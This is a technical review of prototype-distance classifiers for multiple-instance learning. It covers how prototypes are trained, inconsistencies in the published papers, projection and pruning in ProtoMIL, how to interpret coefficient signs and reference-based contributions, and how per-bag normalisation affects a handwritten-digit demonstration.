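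To find a prototype, the program groups all training instances into 100 clusters and tries each cluster centre as a starting point. From each start, it fits β_0 and β_1 with the prototype fixed, moves the prototype with β_0 and β_1 fixed, and repeats until the error stops changing much. It keeps the best result, gives more weight to the bags that the resulting classifier misclassifies, and looks for the next prototype without revising earlier ones. Performance on held-out bags determines how many prototypes to keep.

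Akbas and colleagues also replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, the weighted average

$$\tilde\varphi(X) = \sum_j \pi_j d_j , \qquad \pi_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha d_j}}{\sum_k e^{-\alpha d_k}} ,$$

where d_j is the distance from the prototype to instance j. For distances of 1 and 3, α = 1 gives 1.24 and α = 5 gives 1.0001. They say that the true minimum is unsuitable for gradient descent because it isn't differentiable. In practice this is only a problem when two instances tie for nearest, and later methods use the minimum directly.

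A prototype that can lie anywhere may not correspond to any real image region, so Akbas and colleagues show the regions closest to it instead. For aeroplanes and bicycles, these regions usually overlapped the object. The classifier for television monitors sometimes picked out a window or a door, apparently because its prototypes represented square or frame-like shapes.

### Learning prototypes and coefficients together

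The prototype-distance classifier adjusts all prototypes and all coefficients at once. Yuksekgonul, Sivrikaya and Baydogan (2019), in *Learning Maximally Predictive Prototypes in Multiple Instance Learning*, the preprint that preceded the journal paper, minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, \hat y_i) + \lambda_w \sum_{d=1}^{D} |\beta_d| + \lambda_p \sum_{d=1}^{D} \lVert p_d \rVert + \lambda_d \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \varphi_d(X_i) .$$

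The first term is the cross-entropy loss, where y_i is the label of bag i and ŷ_i is the predicted probability. The second is the same kind of penalty as in MILES and pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero. The third discourages prototypes with extreme values. The fourth is meant to keep prototypes close to real instances, so that they are "semantically meaningful".

Training starts from D random prototypes. For each bag, the program computes the rescaled minimum distances and the loss. It then changes the prototypes and the coefficients slightly to reduce the objective, with a separate learning rate (step size) for each. In the preprint, training makes 100 passes through the data with 24 prototypes and updates after every bag. In the journal version, Sivrikaya and colleagues choose between two and ten prototypes and halve the learning rates every 40 passes.

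Both versions use Adam, a form of gradient descent that changes each number by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. This limits how far a prototype can move. On the second musk data set, the preprint uses a learning rate of 0.00008 for prototypes, and 100 passes through about 92 training bags make about 9,200 steps, so each of a prototype's 166 numbers can move by only about 0.7. Where a prototype ends up may therefore depend heavily on its random starting point, a problem that MIS-Boost reduces by trying 100 starts.

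Sivrikaya and colleagues give the training time as O(ENDKL) for E passes, N bags, D prototypes, at most K instances per bag and L features. For the second musk data set with ten prototypes, one pass compares 6,598 instances with each prototype on 166 features, which takes about 11 million comparisons of single numbers. A hundred passes take 1.1 billion. MILES compares every instance with every other only once, but this takes about 7.2 billion.

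The model is small compared with a neural network but large for the amount of data. It has ten prototypes with 166 features each, ten coefficients and an intercept, so training must fit 1,671 parameters to about 100 bags.

### Only the nearest instance moves a prototype

Leaving aside the penalties and the rescaling, the gradient of one bag's loss with respect to prototype p_d is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_d} = (\hat y - y)\, \beta_d \, \frac{p_d - x^*}{\lVert p_d - x^* \rVert} ,$$

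where x* is the bag's nearest instance to p_d. The other instances don't appear in the formula. Gradient descent moves the prototype in the opposite direction to the gradient, which leads to four cases:

| Coefficient | Positive bag | Negative bag |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Towards the nearest instance | Away from the nearest instance |
| Positive | Away from the nearest instance | Towards the nearest instance |

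A prototype with a negative coefficient thus follows much the same principle as diverse density. For example, bag A from the previous section had a predicted probability of 90%, and its nearest instance to p_1 = (0, 0) was (0, 1). If the bag is positive, plain gradient descent moves p_1 towards (0, 1) by 0.10 times the learning rate. If the bag is negative, p_1 moves away by 0.90 times the learning rate, a larger step because the prediction was badly wrong.

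A prototype can get stuck if it starts in the wrong place, such as near normal tissue, which every slide contains. The nearest patch in every slide is then a normal one. Positive slides pull the prototype towards these patches and negative slides push it away, so the effects largely cancel. A tumour patch further away has no influence, even if it is the only reason for the slide's label. Training also does little to increase the prototype's coefficient, because the minimum distance is about the same for both classes.

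The penalty on coefficients can permanently stop the classification loss from moving a prototype, because the formula gives a zero gradient once β_d is zero. Per-bag normalisation softens this, since every prototype's distance affects the rescaling of the others. Raw distances have one advantage over similarities that level off, which is that their gradient is equally strong at any distance. For the Gaussian similarity exp(−φ²/4), the gradient at distance 10 is less than a billionth of its size at distance 1, so a prototype that starts far from the data would hardly move.

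Prototypes can also duplicate each other. If two of them have the same nearest instance in most bags and coefficients of the same sign, training pulls them towards the same place. The penalty on coefficients doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for −0.5 and −0.5 as for −1 and 0. A user may then mistake one strong piece of evidence for two weak ones.

### Where the papers disagree with themselves

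A penalty that pushes prototypes apart would help against duplicates, and the journal version seems at first to include one. But the authors describe the prototype penalty in four incompatible or partly incompatible ways:

| Where | Penalty on prototypes | Effect of minimising it |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Plus the length of each prototype | Pulls prototypes towards the origin |
| Journal, main objective | Minus the distances between prototypes | Pushes prototypes apart |
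| Journal, pseudocode | Plus the distances between prototypes | Pulls prototypes together |
| Journal, description of experiments | "L2 regularization" | Usually means a pull towards the origin |

The minus sign can't be right if the rest of the formula is taken literally. Moving the prototypes further apart would lower the objective without limit. The cross-entropy loss wouldn't prevent this, because the rescaled distances it depends on stay bounded.

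The distance penalty wouldn't prevent it either. Both versions define φ_d in the objective as the distance after per-bag normalisation, which gives each bag's D distances a mean of zero. Their sum, and therefore the penalty, is always zero. If the program works this way, nothing in the objective specifically keeps prototypes close to real instances. Applying the penalty before normalisation would pull prototypes towards instances that are common to all bags, whether positive or negative, which is not quite the intended effect.

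The conflict between minimum and average distances, mentioned in the previous section, also affects training. If the program takes averages, as in the pseudocode, every instance in the bag pulls or pushes each prototype, though each has little influence in a large bag, so the previous subsection's account of training no longer applies. The pseudocode also includes an early-stopping rule, but as printed it never takes effect because its counter never increases.

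The preprint is also inconsistent about the strength of the penalty on coefficients, which is 0.0003 in the main text but 0.05, or 167 times as large, in the appendix. This matters for interpretation because the penalty's strength helps determine how many prototypes keep a non-zero coefficient.

### What happens without the prototype penalty

The prototype penalty made a large difference in the one experiment that tested it. Sivrikaya and colleagues repeated their cross-validation without it on two data sets. On the second musk data set, the AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.828. On Corel Antique, where the task is to recognise photographs of antiques, it fell from 0.894 to 0.591, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

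They also report that the prototypes' values lay between −2.5 and 2.5 with the penalty and between −5 and 5 without it. This is further evidence against the minus sign, since a penalty that pushes prototypes apart should widen the range. The narrower range fits either a pull towards the origin or a pull towards each other. A pull towards the origin is the most likely, because the preprint and the description of the experiments both support it.

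Sivrikaya and colleagues suggest that extreme values lead to overfitting, where the model fits peculiarities of the training bags. This is plausible for the musk data, with up to 1,671 adjustable numbers and 102 bags. It is less convincing for Corel Antique, where instances have only nine features, so a model with ten prototypes has 101 adjustable numbers. That dataset has 2,000 bags, although only 100 are positive. Yet the AUC fell much further on Corel Antique than on the musk data. Training may instead have failed to find useful prototypes without the penalty. Comparing the AUC on training and test bags would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports only one average for each case.

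Accuracy also depends on the number of prototypes. On the second musk data set, it was poor with fewer than six prototypes and best with ten, the largest number tested. A model with two prototypes is much easier to read, but it would be less accurate on this data set.

### The best prototype need not be a real instance

Methods such as MILES consider only training instances as prototypes. Suehiro and colleagues examine this choice with a representer theorem, a result that says what form an optimal solution must take. In their method, which like MIS-Boost adds one shapelet at a time, each step looks for the vector u that maximises

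$$\sum_i y_i d_i \max_{x \in X_i} \langle u, \Phi(x) \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert u \rVert \le 1 .$$

Here the labels y_i are 1 or −1, and d_i is the current weight of bag i. The theorem states that the best shapelet has the form

$$u = \sum_z \alpha_z \Phi(z) ,$$

where z runs over all training instances and the α_z are ordinary numbers, which may be negative.

The theorem holds because u can be split into a weighted sum of the vectors Φ(z) and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part has no effect on any similarity to a training instance but uses up some of the permitted length, so it can be dropped. We then only need to find one weight per training instance, instead of searching a possibly infinite-dimensional space.

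Suehiro and colleagues write that the theorem justifies choosing shapelets from the training instances, but it does so only in part, because the best shapelet may be a combination of several instances. Suppose two positive bags have equal weights and contain one instance each, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and Φ leaves instances unchanged. The best shapelet is (0.71, 0.71), whose similarities to the two bags add up to 1.41. Using either instance as the shapelet gives a sum of only 1.

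With a Gaussian similarity, the best shapelet may not correspond to a single point in the space of instances, so there may be no one patch or curve to show the user. Suehiro and colleagues therefore offer a version that limits the sum of the absolute values |α_z|, for the same reason that MILES limits its weights. Each shapelet then tends to combine only a few real instances, which a program can display with their weights.

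The theorem doesn't apply directly to the prototype-distance classifier, because negative distance isn't a kernel. But the same conflict arises, because a prototype that can lie anywhere may classify better, while a real instance is easier to show to a person.

### Projection and pruning

One way to resolve the conflict is to learn prototypes freely and then replace each with a real instance. *ProtoMIL* (Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues, 2021) does this for tissue slides. A neural network embeds the patches, and each prototype is a point in the embedding space, assigned in advance to one class. The model measures how similar each patch is to each prototype and combines the similarities with attention pooling. Extra terms in the loss pull prototypes of the correct class towards patches with high attention and push the others away. Rymarczyk and colleagues warn that without such terms the model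 may end up with prototypes of the negative class only.

After an initial round of training comes projection. For a prototype p of class c, this is the step

$$p \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_c} \lVert z - p \rVert ,$$

where Z_c contains the embeddings from all training bags with label c. (Strictly, these embeddings describe small parts of patches.) The program then retrains the final layer with the prototypes held fixed, and repeats both steps several times.

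Neither version of the prototype-distance paper includes this projection step, but it would be easy to add. If projection moves prototype p_d by a distance δ_d, each bag's minimum distance to that prototype changes by at most δ_d. Without per-bag normalisation, a bag's score therefore changes by at most Σ|β_d|δ_d, and any bag whose score is further than this from zero keeps its label.

In the two-bag example from the previous section, projection could move p_1 from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and p_2 from (4, 0) to (4, 1). Each moves by one unit, and the coefficients are −1 and 1, so no score can change by more than 2. Bag A's score rises from 2.16 to 2.24, and bag B's falls from −2 to −3.16. Refitting the coefficients afterwards, as in ProtoMIL, removes this limit but may recover some lost accuracy.

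Projection guarantees that a "positive" prototype comes from a positive slide, but not that it shows a tumour. In Camelyon16, a collection of breast cancer slides, less than 10% of the patches contain tumour tissue. A positive prototype could therefore show normal tissue from a malignant slide.

Pruning is meant to catch such cases. The program finds the six training patches nearest to each prototype and removes the prototype if too few of them come from slides of its own class. A prototype of normal tissue should have neighbours from both malignant and non-malignant slides, while a tumour prototype's neighbours should come almost entirely from malignant ones. The program automatically sets the cut-off so that it removes at most 40% of the prototypes, then retrains the attention and final layers.

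Rymarczyk and colleagues report these results before and after pruning:

| Data set | Prototypes | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisque (breast) | 20 → 13.6 | 76.7% → 73.0% | 0.886 → 0.867 |
| Colon Cancer | 20 → 15.7 | 81.3% → 81.8% | 0.932 → 0.880 |
| Camelyon16 (breast) | 10 → 6.4 | 87.3% → 85.9% | 0.935 → 0.937 |
| TCGA-NSCLC (lung) | 10 → 7.6 | 83.7% → 81.1% | 0.918 → 0.880 |
| TCGA-RCC (kidney) | 10 → 6.2 | 94.7% → 91.5% | 0.988 → 0.955 |

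After pruning, accuracy fell on four of the five data sets, and the AUC on the lung data fell by 0.038, more than ten times its reported standard error of 0.003. The paper still concludes that pruning usually causes no noticeable loss, and names only the AUC on Colon Cancer as an exception.

The kidney row probably contains an error that overstates the loss from pruning. Its "before" figures are the same as those the paper reports elsewhere for a competing model, TransMIL. ProtoMIL's own figures in that comparison are 92.8% accuracy and 0.961 AUC, which would reduce the losses to 1.3 percentage points and 0.006. The table also doesn't show how much performance was lost in projection, because the models went through it before pruning.

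## What the sign and size of a coefficient say

Once training has fixed the prototypes, the classifier's behaviour depends only on one coefficient per prototype and the intercept β_0. Because the features are distances, the signs of the coefficients have the reverse of their usual meaning. The calculations below use raw minimum distances, without the per-bag normalisation in the published model.

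### The sign

In most linear classifiers, a feature grows when there is more of something, so a positive coefficient means that having more of it raises the score. A minimum distance shrinks when the bag contains something more like the prototype. A negative coefficient on a distance therefore means that a close match counts in favour of the label:

| Feature | Negative coefficient | Positive coefficient |
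|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance to the prototype | A close match counts for the label | A close match counts against the label |
| Maximum similarity to the prototype | A close match counts against the label | A close match counts for the label |

Take the two small bags again, with minimum distances of (1, 3.16) for A and (3, 1) for B, and let β_0 = 1, β_1 = −1 and β_2 = +0.5. The scores are

$$z_A = 1 - 1 + 0.5 \times 3.16 = 1.58, \qquad z_B = 1 - 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = -1.5 ,$$

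which give probabilities of 0.83 and 0.18. Bag A has an instance close to p_1, which counts for the label, and nothing very close to p_2, which counts against it. Bag B has a close match only to p_2.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) published a full set of such coefficients in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Their neural network classifies single images of handwritten digits by their squared distances to 15 prototypes. Each digit from 0 to 9 has its own score, with one coefficient per prototype. For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative coefficient is in the score for the digit that the prototype looks like. For example, a prototype that looks like a 0 has a coefficient of −25.66 in the score for 0 and none below −1.8 in the other nine scores.

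The last prototype looks like a 2, but its coefficient is −2.69 for the digit 2, −4.14 for 8 and −4.82 for 7. Li and colleagues suggest that the three digits share it because the shape resembles a 7 if you cover its tail and an 8 if you join two of its ends. With several classes, only the differences between their scores affect the probabilities. To compare 2 with 7, we can therefore subtract the coefficient for 7 from the one for 2, which gives −2.69 − (−4.82) = +2.13. Being close to this prototype thus counts for 7 and against 2, even though it looks like a 2 and its coefficient for 2 is negative.

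*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), by some of the same researchers, introduced ProtoPNet, a later network for recognising birds that uses similarities. It starts training with a coefficient of +1 for prototypes of a bird's own species and −0.5 for those of other species. In both networks, resemblance to a class's own prototypes counts as evidence for that class, but the coefficients have opposite signs. A user therefore needs to know whether a model uses distances or similarities before interpreting any sign.

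### Contributions depend on a reference

The product β_dφ_d gives each prototype's contribution to a particular bag's score, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the feature is implicitly compared with a value of zero. A distance of zero is a perfect match, so a prototype with a negative coefficient can never make a positive contribution on this basis. Bag A would get −1 for its instance near p_1, even though that instance is good evidence for the label.

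The same product is more natural with a similarity that levels off at zero, because a similarity of zero means that the bag contains nothing like the prototype.

For distances, it is better to choose the reference explicitly. If r_d is the reference distance for prototype d, the score splits into

$$z = \Big(\beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d r_d\Big) + \sum_d \beta_d (\varphi_d - r_d) .$$

The part in brackets is the score of a bag with the reference distances. Each remaining term is one prototype's contribution, and these contributions sum exactly to the difference between the score of the bag being explained and the reference score.

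Suppose that the average distances over the training bags are (2, 2) and that a typical negative bag has distances (4, 0.5). The contributions are then:

| Reference distances | Score of reference | A: from p_1 | A: from p_2 | B: from p_1 | B: from p_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 1 | −1 | +1.58 | −3 | +0.50 |
| Training mean (2, 2) | 0 | +1 | +0.58 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Typical negative bag (4, 0.5) | −2.75 | +3 | +1.33 | +1 | +0.25 |

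Each bag's score is the same in every row, but the apparent evidence changes with the reference point. Both of bag B's distances count against the label when compared with the training mean, but for it when compared with a typical negative bag. For example, B is further from p_1 than average but closer than a typical negative bag is. The classifier gives B a probability of only 0.18 in either case.

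The difference between a prototype's contributions to two bags doesn't depend on the reference. In every row, p_1 contributes 2 more to A than to B, and p_2 contributes 1.08 more. A user who wants to know why A scored higher than B can therefore use B as the reference.

How a feature is coded can also change its contribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues give an example with a model that uses height, weight and gender. With a reference of zero, gender contributes 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, for the same man and the same prediction. With the mean as the reference, the contribution is the same under both codings. The same happens with a prototype if we replace φ_1 with the crude similarity 5 − φ_1 and adjust the intercept. The coefficient changes from −1 to +1, and with a zero reference, bag A's contribution from p_1 changes from −1 to +4. With the training mean as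 the reference, it stays at +1.

The training mean also has some theoretical support. Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit, reveal the features one at a time and average the resulting changes in the expected score over all possible orders. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that for a linear model with independent features, the result is exactly

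$$\beta_d \, (\varphi_d - \text{mean of } \varphi_d) .$$

The proof works because revealing a feature changes the expected score by this amount, regardless of which features were revealed before it. If the features are related, as distances measured from the same bag usually are, revealing one also changes the expected values of the others. Researchers then have to decide whether to count that change, and the formula still holds if they ignore it.

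The choice of reference matters in other applications too. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) found that changing the reference could affect the explanation of a loan decision as much as the applicant's profile did. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, found that simplistic references such as zero were still common in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that dependence on the reference isn't a defect as long as researchers state which one they used, because changing the reference changes the question being answered. This seems right for the prototype-distance classifier. A pathologist who asks why a slide looks worse than a healthy one needs a healthy slide as the reference, not the average of a collection in which half the slides are malignant.

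### From log-odds to probabilities

Contributions add up in the score, which is in log-odds, but not in the probability. If bag A's distance to p_1 grows by one unit and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 37% of their previous value and the probability falls from 83% to 64%. The same change in bag B reduces the odds by the same factor, but the probability falls from 18% to 8%. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) gives a similar warning about its logistic regression, which predicts whether language models answer financial questions correctly. Its coefficient of 0.332 per reasoning step means that each additional step raises the odds by about 39%, but the change in probability is not a fixed amount.

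Percentage points are easier to think about than log-odds, but the size of a contribution in percentage points depends on the order in which we add the contributions. With the training mean as the reference, bag A starts at a score of 0, or a probability of 50%. Adding p_1's contribution first raises the probability by 23 points to 73%, and adding p_2's then raises it to 83%. If we add p_2's contribution first, p_1's raises the probability by only 19 points.

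As a rough conversion, dividing the coefficient by four gives the largest possible change in probability per unit of distance, because the curve that turns scores into probabilities has a slope of at most 1/4. A coefficient of −1 can therefore lower the probability by at most 25 percentage points per unit of distance.

### The size depends on the units

A coefficient is the change in log-odds per unit of distance, so its size depends on the unit. If we multiply every feature of every instance and prototype by ten, all distances grow tenfold, and coefficients one tenth as large give exactly the same predictions. We therefore can't interpret the size of a coefficient without knowing the scale of the distances. The scale also affects training, because the penalty on coefficients is ten times as large for −1 as for −0.1, even when both give the same predictions at their respective scales.

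Squaring the distances also means that a coefficient no longer gives a fixed change in score per unit of distance. With a coefficient of −1, moving from distance 1 to 2 adds 3 to the squared distance and so lowers the score by 3, while moving from 3 to 4 lowers it by 7. The formula of Sivrikaya and colleagues omits the square root, which makes their published coefficients harder to interpret, especially as Yuksekgonul and colleagues specify ordinary Euclidean distance.

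Coefficients for different prototypes aren't directly comparable, even when all distances are in the same unit. Suppose the standard deviation across the training bags is 0.2 for distances to p_1 and 2 for distances to p_2. If the coefficients are −1 and +0.5, a difference of one standard deviation changes the score by 0.2 through p_1 and by 1 through p_2, so p_2 has five times as much influence even though its coefficient is smaller in magnitude.

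The usual solution is to multiply each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, which gives a standardised coefficient. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which uses a logistic regression with four features, reports standardised coefficients so that their sizes can be compared. *Feature-based analysis of oral narratives from Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025) avoids using its logistic regression's raw weights to measure importance because the features have different scales.

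Another way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among the bags and see how much the model's output changes. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) cites a result that, for linear models with standardised features, this importance corresponds to the size of the coefficient. Replacing one bag's distance with another's changes the score by β_d times the difference between the two distances. For bags drawn at random, the typical size of this change (the root mean square) is 1.41 × |β_d| × the standard deviation of the distances.

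However, a standardised coefficient measures a prototype's influence across a whole collection of bags, so it can be small even when the prototype is decisive for a few of them. Suppose that 1% of slides contain an exact match to a prototype of a rare tumour and the other 99% are all at distance 5. The standard deviation of the distance is about 0.5, so a coefficient of −1 has a standardised size of 0.5. A second prototype with the same coefficient has the same standardised size if half the slides are at distance 4.5 and half at 5.5. Relative to the mean, the second prototype never contributes more than 0.5 in either direction, but the rare-tumour prototype contributes +4.95 to the slides that match it, which is enough to raise the probability from 10% to 94%.

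Standardised coefficients also depend on the collection. If another hospital has more slides with the rare tumour, that prototype's standard deviation there will be larger, even though the classifier is the same.

### Tracing a contribution to an instance

Each minimum distance comes from a particular instance, so a program can trace a prototype's contribution back to that instance:

1. For prototype p_d, find the instance x* in the bag with the smallest distance to it.
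2. Calculate the contribution β_d(φ_d − r_d) with a stated reference.
3. Show x* next to the prototype, or next to the real instance nearest to the prototype, together with the contribution.

ProtoPNet presents its results similarly. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it draws boxes around the bird's head and wing and shows the prototype each one matches, with similarities of 6.5 and 4.4.

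For a distance classifier, we can also see which features make an instance differ from the prototype, because the squared distance is a sum with one term per feature. In bag A, the nearest instance to p_2 = (4, 0) is (5, 3). The squared distance is 1 + 9 = 10, so the second feature accounts for 90% of it.

A traced contribution isn't necessarily the effect of having that instance in the bag. With the training mean as the reference, bag A's score of 1.58 consists of +1 from p_1, traced to (0, 1), and +0.58 from p_2, traced to (5, 3). Deleting each instance in turn gives a different picture:

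| Instance in bag A | Traced contribution | Score after deleting it | Effect of having it in the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +1 | −3.25 | +4.83 |
| (5, 3) | +0.58 | 2.06 | −0.48 |

The traced contribution of (5, 3) is positive because bag A is further than average from p_2, and a match to p_2 counts against the label. But the presence of (5, 3) lowers the score, since without it the bag would be even further from p_2. Highlighting (5, 3) as evidence for the label would be misleading, because the evidence is that nothing in the bag is closer to p_2.

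Adding an instance to a bag never increases the bag's minimum distance to a prototype, so the sign table applies directly to the effect of an instance's presence. It applies to the sign of a traced contribution only if the bag is closer to the prototype than the reference is.

Deletion can understate the importance of near-duplicates. If a slide has two identical tumour patches, deleting either one changes nothing, although deleting both may flip the prediction. Splitting the contribution equally, as Chen and colleagues do for exact ties in MILES, at least gives both patches some credit.

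### Global, local and causal statements

A coefficient describes the classifier globally, since it gives the change in score per unit of distance for every bag. A contribution is local and describes one bag relative to one reference. *From interpretability to inference* (2019) notes that linear models are special in providing both at once. The two can still give different impressions. For example, a prototype with a large coefficient contributes nothing to the score of a bag that lies at the reference distance from it.

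Neither kind of statement describes causes in the world. Sarpong and Commey list mistaken claims from published work, including the claim that one feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) treats the signs of its logistic regression coefficients more cautiously, as associations with the log-odds given the other features, not as causal effects.

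Suppose again that the malignant slides in a collection have pen marks, and that training places a prototype with a negative coefficient on the ink. Digitally removing the ink from a slide would lower its score. In that sense, the ink causes the prediction, but adding or removing it doesn't change whether the patient has a tumour. Chen, Covert and colleagues make the same distinction between changing the numbers that enter a model and changing the things those numbers represent.

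### When the interpretation is exact

The statement "one unit closer to this prototype changes the score by −β_d" is exactly true of the classifier under two conditions. The first is that the distances are raw or on a fixed scale. Dividing every bag's distance to p_1 by the same constant meets this condition, because the coefficient can be multiplied by that constant to compensate. Per-bag normalisation violates it, because changing one distance also changes the rescaled values of the others.

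The second condition is that the other distances stay the same, which isn't always possible. A bag's distances to p_1 and p_2 can't differ by more than four units, the gap between the prototypes. Bag A's distance to p_2 therefore can't rise from 3.16 to 5.16 while its distance to p_1 stays at 1. The formula still gives a score for those distances, but the score doesn't apply to any real bag. Even when a change is possible, it is a poor guide to how real bags differ if the distances usually rise and fall together.

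A person must also know what the prototype represents to turn the statement into one about tumours or digits. Both conditions hold when the distances are raw and a slide moves closer to p_1 alone. But if the patches nearest to p_1 are pen marks, "a tumour counts for the label" is the wrong explanation, even though the coefficient of −1 is still correct.

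## The handwritten-digit demonstration and the effect of normalisation

A coefficient can be interpreted exactly only if the classifier receives raw distances, but the published method rescales each bag's distances first. This affects how we should read the only interpretability experiment in the two papers, which uses bags of handwritten digits.

### Finding a 9 with two prototypes

The task is to find the bags that contain a 9, the same task on which Ilse and colleagues first tried attention pooling. They chose 9 because it is easy to mistake for a 4 or a 7. The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels.

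Sivrikaya and colleagues trained a classifier with minimum distances and only two prototypes on this task, and another on bags that are positive if they contain a 5. Each prototype is a list of pixel values, so they could print it as an image with its coefficient underneath:

| Target digit | Left prototype | Right prototype | Gap between coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.328 | −0.359 | 0.687 |
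| 5 | 0.265 | −0.359 | 0.624 |

In the first model, the right prototype "looks a lot like a 9". Its coefficient is negative, so the paper concludes that a larger minimum distance to it lowers the probability of a positive label. The left prototype has a positive coefficient, so a larger distance to it raises the probability. The paper says the same analysis applies to the 5. It doesn't say what the left prototype looks like, or why being far from it should suggest that a bag contains a 9. The value −0.359 appears in both tasks, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

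In their conclusion, they call the prototypes "perfectly interpretable", but their evidence is one model per task. They report no intercept, accuracy, bag size or number of training bags for either model. Without an accuracy figure, we can't tell whether the two prototypes explain a classifier that works. Ilse and colleagues, by contrast, scored their models on 1,000 test bags, with three average bag sizes and between 50 and 500 training bags.

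There was also no user study to check whether people who see the prototypes and coefficients can predict what the model will do, and no test of whether the explanation is faithful. A faithfulness test would be easy with MNIST because every image has its own label. A researcher could delete all the 9s from positive bags, add a 9 to negative ones, and check that the probability moves in the right direction each time.

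### What normalisation removes

Per-bag normalisation takes a bag's D minimum distances, subtracts their mean m and divides by their standard deviation s:

$$\psi_d(X) = \frac{\varphi_d(X) - m(X)}{s(X)} , \qquad m = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \varphi_d , \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_d (\varphi_d - m)^2} .$$

The classifier then applies its coefficients to the normalised distances ψ_d. Both m and s come from the bag itself, so they differ from bag to bag.

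Sivrikaya and colleagues normalise the distances because very large or very small values can disturb both the gradient updates and the fitting of the coefficients. They also observed that training converges faster with normalisation. They argue that it keeps the "shape" of the distances, since it only recentres and rescales them. Within one bag, it does preserve the order of the distances and the ratios of the gaps between them, but it discards how far the bag is from the prototypes overall and how large the gaps are.

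*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) describes the same operation geometrically. Subtracting the mean projects a list of D numbers onto the flat space of lists that sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives every list the same Euclidean length, √D. The possible results form a sphere with D − 2 dimensions (*Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, 2026). With ten prototypes, the sphere has eight dimensions. With three, it is a circle, so a single angle describes each bag, and with two, it is just two points.

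### Two prototypes leave one bit

With two prototypes, the mean of the distances φ_1 and φ_2 is halfway between them, and their standard deviation is half the gap, |φ_1 − φ_2|/2. Each distance is therefore one standard deviation from the mean. The normalised distances are (−1, +1) if the bag is closer to p_1 and (+1, −1) if it is closer to p_2. If the distances are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which turns a tie into (0, 0).

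A two-prototype classifier with normalisation thus registers only which prototype is nearer. For the model that looks for a 9, the score is

$$z = \beta_0 + 0.328 + 0.359 = \beta_0 + 0.687$$

if the bag is closer to the 9-like prototype, and β_0 − 0.687 if it is closer to the other one. If the intercept is zero, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33, and the model never gives any others except in a tie. In the model that looks for a 5, they are 0.65 and 0.35. A different intercept would shift both probabilities, but in the 9 task the odds in the two cases would still differ by a factor of 3.95. If the intercept were above 0.687 or below −0.687, every bag would get the same label.

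Some invented distances show how much this changes the model. The table applies the published coefficients with and without normalisation, with the intercept set to zero:

| Distance to left prototype | Distance to 9-like prototype | Score from raw distances | Score after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 9.9 | −0.27 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 6 | −0.51 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 9 | −1.59 | −0.69 |

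With normalisation, a bag at distance 9.9 from the 9-like prototype scores as high as one at distance 6, because both are closer to it than to the left prototype. The bag in the third row is also at distance 6 from the 9-like prototype, but it gets a negative score. Sivrikaya and colleagues interpret the probability as falling as the distance to the 9-like prototype grows, but with normalisation it falls only when the left prototype becomes the nearer one.

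A bag is positive if its best match to the 9-like prototype is closer than its best match to the left prototype, so the left prototype acts as a threshold that varies from bag to bag. This rule can violate the standard assumption. Suppose we add an image to the bag in the first row, at distance 5 from the left prototype and at least 6 from the 9-like prototype. The distances become (5, 6) and the label flips to negative, although any 9 in the bag is still there.

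With only two possible scores, the ranking of bags is also coarse. If 90% of positive bags and 20% of negative bags are closer to the 9-like prototype, the AUC is (1 + 0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.85. Changing the size of the coefficients can't improve the AUC if the prototypes stay fixed.

The size of the published coefficients is also puzzling if the model used normalisation. When a logistic regression has an intercept and its inputs take only two values, training it to convergence makes the predicted probability for each value equal the proportion of bags with that value that are positive. A probability of 0.67 would then mean that a third of the bags closer to the 9-like prototype contain no 9. The classifier may have been that inaccurate, or training may have stopped early, and the missing accuracy figure would help to tell which.

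### Whether the demonstration used normalisation

All of this depends on whether Sivrikaya and colleagues normalised the distances in the digit experiment, which they don't confirm. They present normalisation as part of the method, define the classifier's inputs as distances "after layer normalization", and say they used it in their benchmark tests. But in describing the digit experiment, they mention only the minimum and the number of prototypes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the experiment in almost the same words in the preprint and don't mention normalisation either. According to the journal paper, the implementation and experiments are in the online repository mertyg/learning-prototypes, which is the natural place to check.

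The coefficients don't settle the matter. If they apply to raw distances, the score in the 9 task is

$$z = \beta_0 + 0.344\,(\varphi_1 - \varphi_2) - 0.016\,(\varphi_1 + \varphi_2) .$$

Even without normalisation, a change in the difference between the distances has 22 times as much effect as an equal change in their sum, so this model mostly compares the two prototypes with each other. The sizes of the distances still matter, and the paper's interpretation of the signs is correct.

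The code could also differ from the formulas by including a gain, a learned number that multiplies each normalised value. Standard layer normalisation, which the paper cites, includes a gain, but the paper's formulas don't. If the code does, the effective coefficient for prototype d is β_d times that prototype's gain, and the printed β_d could be misleading in size or even in sign.

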